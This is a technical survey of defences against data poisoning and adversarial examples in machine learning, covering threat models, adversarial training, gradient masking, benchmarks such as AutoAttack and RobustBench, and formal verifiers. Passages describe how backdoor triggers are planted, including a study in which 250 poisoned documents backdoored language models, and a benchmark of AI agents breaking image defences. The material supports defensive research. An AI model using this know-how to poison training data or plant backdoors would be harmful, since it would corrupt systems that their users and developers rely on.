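# Defences against data poisoning and adversarial examples, and the guarantees they can provide

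## How models are attacked and what a guarantee has to state

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are the two main ways of making a machine-learning system give wrong answers. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or removes some of the data the system learns from. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, once the system is in use, to make the system err on it. Both are integrity attacks, meaning that they corrupt the system's output rather than extract secrets or stop the service. Some defences against them have only withstood testing, while others come with a mathematical proof, though the proofs cover less than a newcomer is likely to assume.

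Attacks on machine learning are older than today's neural networks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin their history with the spam filters of the mid-2000s, which spammers could evade with small changes of wording. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Most of the research followed the discovery, around 2013, that deep image-recognition networks fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice.

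### Classifiers and how they learn

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write a classifier as a function $h_\theta(x)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale picture on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameters $\theta$ are also numbers, billions of them in a large model, and they determine how the function turns an input into an output. The output is usually one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

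Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and a collection of examples with known labels. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs lie from those labels, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

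where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. Developers then measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, on examples they kept out of training.

An attacker can therefore target either the training data or the input. Write access to the training data lets an attacker influence $\theta$, while someone who can only submit inputs has to take $\theta$ as it is and alter $x$. The loss has a gradient with respect to $x$ as well as $\theta$, which helps the second kind of attacker because it shows which small changes to the pixels push the model towards a mistake.

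### Measuring a change to the input

The change an attacker can make to an input must be limited, because a model that outputs "dog" after a photograph of a cat is swapped for one of a dog has made no mistake. This limit is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The altered versions of an input that the threat model permits form the perturbation set, which is often every point within a fixed distance of the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three distances in common use. The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

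Take a picture of three grey pixels, $x = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$, and a linear classifier that computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.6$ and outputs "stop" if the score is positive and "go" if it is negative. The picture scores $1.2 - 0.3 + 1.0 - 1.6 = 0.3$, so the output is "stop". Three altered versions fare differently:

| Altered picture | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Score | Output |
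|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.37, 0.43) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.05 | go |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.50) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | go |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.60) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.80 | stop |

An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 permits the slight change to all three pixels and rules out the large change to one. A limit of one changed pixel does the reverse. The picture in the bottom row lies further from the original than the one in the top row by both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, yet the output stays the same, because the change points the wrong way for the attacker. (This is also why random noise makes a poor test of robustness.)

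*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact safe $\ell_2$ distance for a linear classifier as $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is the constant. The weights $(2, -1, 2)$ have length 3, so the safe $\ell_2$ distance is $0.3/3 = 0.1$, and no shorter change can turn "stop" into "go". For $\ell_\infty$, the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values, 5, so the safe distance is 0.06.

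Much of the weakness of image classifiers comes from small changes adding up across many pixels. If an image has $n$ pixels and a linear model's weights have average size $m$, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and tested it on a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. The paper argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On a large photograph classifier of the time, a change of 0.007 per pixel, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to alter the classification.

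Researchers use these distances for convenience and don't regard them as a model of real attackers. Malware must still work however much an attacker changes its code, and rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels without changing what it shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the distance-based threat model is "highly limited" but defend it because its precision makes principled work possible, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

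### Poisoning, and what else an attacker may want

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to corrupt. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack indiscriminate, or untargeted, if it aims to raise the error rate on test inputs in general. A targeted attack aims to affect only particular inputs chosen by the attacker. It needs less control of the training data than an untargeted attack, because it has to change the model only near a few points. An untargeted attack has to change the model substantially, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes the puzzle as how control of 1% of the training data could cause a 10% rise in test error.

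A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. In the standard version, the attacker adds the trigger, such as a bright sticker, to some training pictures and gives them all the same label. The sticker then reliably predicts that label, so gradient descent trains the model to rely on it. High accuracy on a clean test set is no evidence that the model has no backdoor, because none of the test pictures contain the sticker.

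A poisoning attack can need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples (2025)*, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a threat model that limits the attacker to 0.1% of the data could sound strict and still allow far more than the attack needs.

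Poisoning also happens outside laboratories, and Cinà and colleagues give two examples. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users, learned to make offensive statements. An extremist campaign mislabelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels to corrupt Google's image search.

Computer security traditionally separates integrity from confidentiality and availability. An attack on confidentiality extracts information, such as the model's parameters or the fact that a certain patient's record was in the training data. An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting timely use of the system, for example through inputs that consume excessive computing time. These categories can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues classify untargeted poisoning as an attack on availability, as does *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning (2025)*, on the grounds that a model that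 errs everywhere is unusable. Its users still get answers, though, even if they are wrong, and the classification doesn't affect whether a proof about corrupted training data holds. Poisoning can also be used to attack confidentiality. *Truth Serum (2022)* describes attackers who poison training data to make the model leak other people's records.

### The parts of a guarantee

Carlini and colleagues point out that, without a threat model, the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. *Physical AI (2026)* also warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, since a backdoor that steers a robot to a chosen target and a printed patch that only degrades its performance pose different risks.

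A guarantee has to name the property it protects. In this literature, a certificate is a proof that a stated output cannot change under any attack within the threat model, but that output may be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for everything, so that every input earns a certificate even though the classifier is useless. A more practical worry is that the attacker may have altered the input before the defender computes anything. In the three-pixel example, the altered picture $(0.40,\ 0.30,\ 0.50)$ scores −0.1, so its wrong output "go" comes with a valid certificate for every change shorter than 0.033. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a stated attack size. Computing it requires the true labels, which are known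 for a test set but not for new inputs in deployment.

A guarantee must also limit what the attacker can do, because an attacker with unlimited control of the training data can make the model learn anything. Papernot and colleagues cite a classical result that no learning algorithm can be sure of an error rate of $\epsilon$ if the attacker can modify more than a fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training examples. For 90% accuracy, that fraction is about 9%. The guarantee must also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the results. Carlini and colleagues hold defences to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about its design except a replaceable secret such as a key. If a defence is claimed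 to be safe against $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit may matter for how useful the defence is, but it does not refute the claim.

Then there is the question of which inputs the promise covers. A pointwise guarantee concerns one particular input $x$:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

A marginal guarantee limits how often a system fails on average, for example to at most 5% of inputs in the long run. Those failures may all fall on one kind of input, and an attacker who can choose what to submit will choose that kind. Carlini and colleagues illustrate why a low failure rate protects only against accidents. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

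A small probability of failure can still be harmless, depending on where the randomness comes from. Cohen and colleagues' certificates have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but that chance comes from random noise that the defender draws while computing the certificate, and the attacker cannot influence it. Assumptions need the same scrutiny. A certificate about altered inputs assumes that nobody has tampered with the weights or the software, while a cryptographic proof usually rests on a hardness assumption, the belief that no feasible computation can solve a certain problem.

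When a defender relies on many certificates at once, their failure probabilities add up. A thousand certificates, each with a 0.1% chance of error, give no assurance that all thousand hold. To be 99.9% sure that they all hold, the defender needs each one to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of error.

Two sound guarantees, one against poisoning and one against altered inputs, may not cover an attack that uses both. Let $f$ be the model trained on clean data and $f'$ the model trained on poisoned data. Suppose one proof shows that poisoning cannot change the prediction on the original input $x$, so $f'(x) = f(x)$, and another shows that altering the input to $x'$ cannot change the clean model's prediction, so $f(x') = f(x)$. Even together, the proofs imply nothing about $f'(x')$, the poisoned model's prediction on the altered input. Backdoor attacks exploit this case, and Vassilev and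 colleagues identify them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Differential privacy bounds how far one record can shift the output distribution of a randomised algorithm, and its guarantees are easier to combine because the bounds for successive uses can be added.

### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim that defenders make is "no attack we tried succeeded". Defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The 0.5% figure was correct for the old attacks, but the defence had stopped those without removing the adversarial examples. A better attack can lower robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly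 under a stated set of attacks, and no amount of testing can turn that figure into a proof of robustness. This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

A certificate guarantees that no attack in a given set can succeed on a given input. The three-pixel picture has one at $\ell_2$ distance 0.1, which can be shown by arithmetic. That arithmetic is infeasible for large networks, so Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they reached 49% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a distance of 3, certified accuracy was 12%. A distance of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Photographs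 without a certificate may still be safe, but the method could not prove it.

The strongest guarantee is that no attacker of a given kind can succeed on any input. No useful classifier can satisfy this literally, because two pictures on opposite sides of the boundary between "stop" and "go" can be arbitrarily close together. Cullen and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem by letting the model abstain. Suppose the three-pixel classifier withholds its answer whenever the score is within 0.15 of zero. Any picture it labels "stop" then differs in score by more than 0.3 from any picture it labels "go", so the two are more than 0.1 apart. An attacker limited to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 therefore cannot turn one answer into the other, whatever picture he starts from. He can still make the model abstain on many pictures, and the proof does not show that the model's answers are correct.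 Cryptographers routinely prove claims this general about signatures and encryption. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that most defences in use are relied on because they appear to work.

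## Adversarial training and other tested defences against altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most studied defence against adversarial examples, but it offers no proven guarantee of robustness. The developer attacks the model during training and adjusts its parameters until it classifies the altered pictures correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple version in 2014, with one attack step per picture. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The measured robustness of adversarially trained models has risen considerably since then, while most rival defences have done much worse under competent attack.

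### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training lowers the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that the threat model permits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem in this form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad S=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

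Here $y$ is the correct label of the picture $x$, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The maximum represents the attacker, who knows $\theta$ and picks the most damaging $\delta$ for each picture. The minimum represents the developer, who picks the $\theta$ that does best against such an attacker.

Training alternates between the two. The inner search starts from a small random change and then repeats the step

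$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, every pixel moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here it increases the loss. After the last step, the developer keeps $\delta$ fixed and makes one gradient-descent update to $\theta$, using the altered pictures with their correct labels.

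The three-pixel classifier is again a useful example. It gave the picture $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$ a score of 0.3 and therefore the output "stop", which we assume is correct. For simplicity, the search starts from the unaltered picture, with a step size of 0.04 and a limit of 0.1 on the total change to each pixel. The first step reaches $(0.56,\ 0.34,\ 0.46)$, with a score of 0.1. The second reaches $(0.52,\ 0.38,\ 0.42)$, with a score of −0.1, and the output becomes "go". A third step would bring the total change to each pixel to 0.12, so the projection cuts it to 0.1 and the search ends at $(0.50,\ 0.40,\ 0.40)$, with a score of −0.2.

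With the common logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, and step size $\eta=0.5$, one update at the altered picture changes the weights from $(2,\ -1,\ 2)$ to about $(2.14,\ -0.89,\ 2.11)$ and the constant from −1.6 to −1.33. The original picture now scores 0.75, and the worst permitted change lowers this only to 0.23, so the output stays "stop". But a "go" picture at $(0.50,\ 0.40,\ 0.40)$ would now get the wrong label. Training goes through the whole data set many times and settles on a compromise between such conflicting examples.

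For a linear classifier, the search for the most damaging change to an input reaches the true maximum, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. For a deep network, it may stop at a less damaging change. The developer is then minimising an underestimate of the attacker's best result, so adversarial training produces no certificate that this result is low.

The inner search also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten inner steps, and by their count each training iteration takes nine times as much as an ordinary one. Single-step training takes much less but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the model loses its resistance to longer searches but still withstands the single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs.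 With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy was 50.45% on a small network. Only multi-step training did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

More training data helps a great deal. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Trained only on the collection's own pictures, the network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of the training pictures came from an image generator, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Both rose, so at least part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness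 is due to a shortage of data.

Many recent systems, including Wu and colleagues', also use a loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the outputs for the clean and altered pictures differ. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell by about two points. Robust accuracy peaked at $\beta=3$ and then fell slightly.

### Detecting or cleaning altered inputs

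According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), most other defences either detect and reject altered inputs or try to remove the alteration before classifying. Both are attractive because a developer can add them to an existing model without retraining it.

A detector is usually a second classifier that separates genuine pictures from altered ones. An attacker who knows about it can search for a picture that fools both the detector and the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper.

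Purification puts the input through some process that should wash out a small change, such as compression or, in more recent work, a diffusion model. The diffusion model, a kind of image generator, adds noise to the picture and then removes it step by step, ideally along with the attacker's change. Early tests made this look strong. In Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), a review of how researchers test defences, the later history is less happy. Kassis and colleagues found two mistakes in the tests: the gradients through the long chain of denoising steps were wrong, and the testers had tried too few random draws. Once they corrected both, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that purified the picture several times and took a majority vote. (Randomised smoothing also relies on a vote, but one with a proof behind it.)

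### Why tests overstate robustness

According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient masking is the most common reason for a false claim of robustness. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless for guiding an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the original three-pixel classifier. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the search described above stays at the original picture. A careless tester would report that the attack failed. But rounding doesn't change the picture $(0.50,\ 0.40,\ 0.40)$, which the classifier still labels "go". An attacker can find this picture immediately by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients and applying it only to check the result.

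Gradient masking is harder to spot in real defences. The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, or randomness that makes each gradient unreliable. Adversarially trained models can have the problem too. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found masking in models trained with TRADES under some settings. Developers have little incentive to look for masking, since an attack that fails because of it gives the same test result as a defence that works.

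Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference by Talluri's count, or eight by Carlini and colleagues' count. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020, and Croce and colleagues broke nine more in 2022. Carlini and colleagues write that breaking one defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break several and explain what the failures have in common.

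These were adaptive attacks, which take an expert some time to design for each defence. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) is a standard substitute. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, each with a different loss. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and relies only on how the output responds to random square-shaped changes, which makes it useful against masking. Testers have nothing to tune, so they cannot choose weak settings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. Talluri recounts that robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

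RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on defended image classifiers but ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced. Four defences on its CIFAR-10 list have clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 2%, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

AutoAttack can be too lenient as well. The leaderboard contains several cases in which researchers took an adversarially trained model, added a component, and gained a few points under AutoAttack. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages. Another is a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Testers then attacked these models in ways that took account of the addition:

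| Component and test collection | Base model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four rows the gain disappears and the result is slightly below that of the base model. I would not read much into the deficits, since the base models did not face exactly the same attacks. But these results are no evidence that the additions made the models harder to fool. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

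### Where the results stand

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Madry and colleagues' 2018 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. By 2023 the best entry had passed 70%, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Their model still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, because the adapted attack had moved the 75.28% model down to second. Wu and colleagues' largest network, which is missing from that copy, has a higher clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97%. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so, given the table above, the difference of about a point is not settled.

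On tiny pictures in ten classes, with a change of 3% per pixel, a model that resists the best attacks on roughly three pictures in four is near the top of the field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy such models lose on unaltered pictures. Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of ordinary models from that of all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench lists. The Results depend heavily on which ordinary model is chosen, so he used several reference points. One is the best ordinary model on record for the same collection. Another is an ordinary model of the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. Bunzel had an exact match for 90 of the 186 models and used a related architecture for most of the others. The last column below uses only the exact matches.

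| Collection and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

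The gaps, in percentage points, are averages over models going back to 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose today. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model, the 75.28% one, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. That is a gap of 5.9 points, and it means the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images (6.4% against 0.5%). Some of this difference comes from the architecture and some from the training, and theorists disagree about how much is unavoidable.

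### Whether more computing power would close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out in 2024 whether the field had simply not trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For pictures of perfect quality it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

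where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The exponents are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight above. The first two terms shrink as the developer spends more, and $E$ remains however much he spends. Translated into accuracy, the fit levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own best model took a little over $10^{21}$.

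The forecast is a long extrapolation, from measurements in the low seventies to a ceiling at 90%, and it covers only one family of networks, the WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' result with a different architecture suggests that at least the compute estimate is specific to a particular recipe. I find the other half of the study more convincing.

Under AutoAttack, the team's best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The researchers called a picture valid if two of the four judges got it right, or if one human did so with high confidence. They found 727 pictures invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, most of the humans had made the same wrong choice as the model. One attacked picture of a horse, for example,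 no longer looked like a horse to the human judges.

The humans would have averaged 90.46% on the full set, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly. The claim that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label comes from this figure, although the stricter count gives 727 in 10,000, or about 7%. Three judges from the same laboratory are a small sample, and the close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. But even a small sample can show that some permitted changes alter what a picture shows, which the limit of 8/255 was supposed to prevent. A classifier could score 100% on this test only by giving the old label to pictures that people now read differently, so some of the missing 26 points are due to a fault in the threat model. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49%, which means it still misclassifies about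 a fifth of the valid ones.

### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks take skilled labour, and language models can now do some of it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how much they can do. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct image defences with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46 of the papers. Those papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 tidier ones written as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and a limit on how much it may alter each image, and must produce 1,000 altered images. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

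In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name for the real defences, broke 30%. In an earlier test on 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 into a form it could run on its own inputs, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. None of the agents in that test broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, but relying on old software does not make a defence secure.

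Agents have become far better at software work since mid-2025, so 37% is best treated as a minimum. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a successful attack as conclusive evidence about a defence, because they sometimes had to run simplified versions. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because the obstacle was often old or untidy code.

### What a robust-accuracy figure proves

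A model's true robust accuracy on a test set is the share of pictures that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack can miss adversarial examples, but the tester confirms each one it finds by running the model on the altered picture. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore always at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

The 73.71% reported by Bartoldson and colleagues is an upper limit on $R$. For 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, the testers found a permitted version that the model gets wrong, including 632 that it gets wrong unaltered. For the remaining 7,371, they know only that four attacks failed. A better search might find an adversarial example for any of those pictures, so the result sets no lower limit on $R$. Judging from the record of adversarial training since 2018, I think a sudden collapse in the measured accuracy is unlikely.

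The figure also applies to only one perturbation set. Talluri describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When they took the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved.

A defence's measured accuracy does not carry over directly to a system in use. A test set of 10,000 pictures estimates accuracy on new pictures of the same kind, drawn at random, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. But if the model fails on a quarter of pictures, an attacker can use a copy of the model to find one of these and submit it.

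A lower limit on $R$ has to come from a proof. One of the older models on RobustBench, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its developers proved a lower limit of 32.24%. AutoAttack's estimate for this model is therefore at most 0.4 percentage points too high.

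## Certificates that a prediction survives small changes to the input

There are three main ways to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter a classifier's output. The first is to use a program that calculates what the network does to the whole set of permitted inputs at once. The second is to build a network whose scores change only slowly as the input changes, so that if one class scores far enough above the others, no permitted change can overturn the result. The third, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier but usually requires running it thousands of times for each input.

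### Sound and complete verifiers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that receives a classifier, an input $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$. It either certifies that the output is the same for every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$, or returns "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it always either proves the claim or finds a counterexample.

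A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. AutoAttack, used as a verifier, would be complete but unsound, because it would pass pictures whose adversarial examples it had failed to find. Security depends on soundness. If a verifier is sound but incomplete, its certified accuracy may be too low but cannot be too high.

### Intervals and straight-line bounds

A typical image network alternates between computing weighted sums of its current values and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A unit that computes one of these sums and applies the function to it is called a neuron.

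Interval bound propagation runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of the picture $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$ by up to 0.05. The pixels then lie in $[0.55, 0.65]$, $[0.25, 0.35]$ and $[0.45, 0.55]$, and the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.6$ lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The score is always positive, so the output "stop" has a certificate. In a deeper network, each layer passes its ranges to the next, and a ReLU replaces any negative endpoint with zero. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range exceeds the highest score in every other class's range, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

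The ranges are exact in this example because each pixel enters the score only once, but they become too wide when the same quantity enters twice. For example, if $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gets $[-0.2,\ 0.2]$. In a deep network, every pixel feeds many neurons whose outputs later recombine, so this error arises repeatedly. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the final ranges are usually too wide to certify anything.

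A tighter method keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It then recognises that $x - x$ cancels. ReLUs cause the difficulty, since no single straight line follows the bend. A convex relaxation encloses the bend between two lines. If the sum $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

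Suppose a network outputs the difference between two neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ again between −0.1 and 0.1, so the true output is always 0. Intervals place each neuron in $[0,\ 0.1]$ and the difference in $[-0.1,\ 0.1]$. With the two lines, each neuron lies below $0.5x + 0.05$ and above $\alpha x$. Choosing $\alpha = 0.5$ cancels the $x$ terms and narrows the range to $[-0.05,\ 0.05]$, half the width, whereas $\alpha = 0$ gives the same range as intervals. Modern verifiers therefore use gradient methods to find good slopes for all the neurons together.

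### Exact verification

Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. If $x \ge 0$, both neurons output $x$, and if $x \le 0$, both output 0. The difference is 0 either way, which completes the proof. With $k$ neurons whose sign is undecided there may be $2^k$ cases, so verifiers use branch and bound, splitting on one neuron at a time and dropping a case as soon as the straight-line bounds settle it. The problem is NP-complete and remains intractable in the worst case, but many practical cases are far easier.

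Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen verifiers performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, with networks for tasks ranging from recognising images to avoiding aircraft collisions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the techniques above and solved 3,164 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

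These totals include many easy problems. A harder test used six image classifiers trained specifically for certification. Their training loss included the interval bounds, so that gradient descent favoured networks whose ranges stay narrow. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 pictures on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time.

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Another 1.34% of the checks timed out, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. Attacks alone can give only an upper bound. But the network classifies just 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 94% for Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained model. That model is probably also robust on many more pictures, but a developer who chooses it has no proof of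 this.

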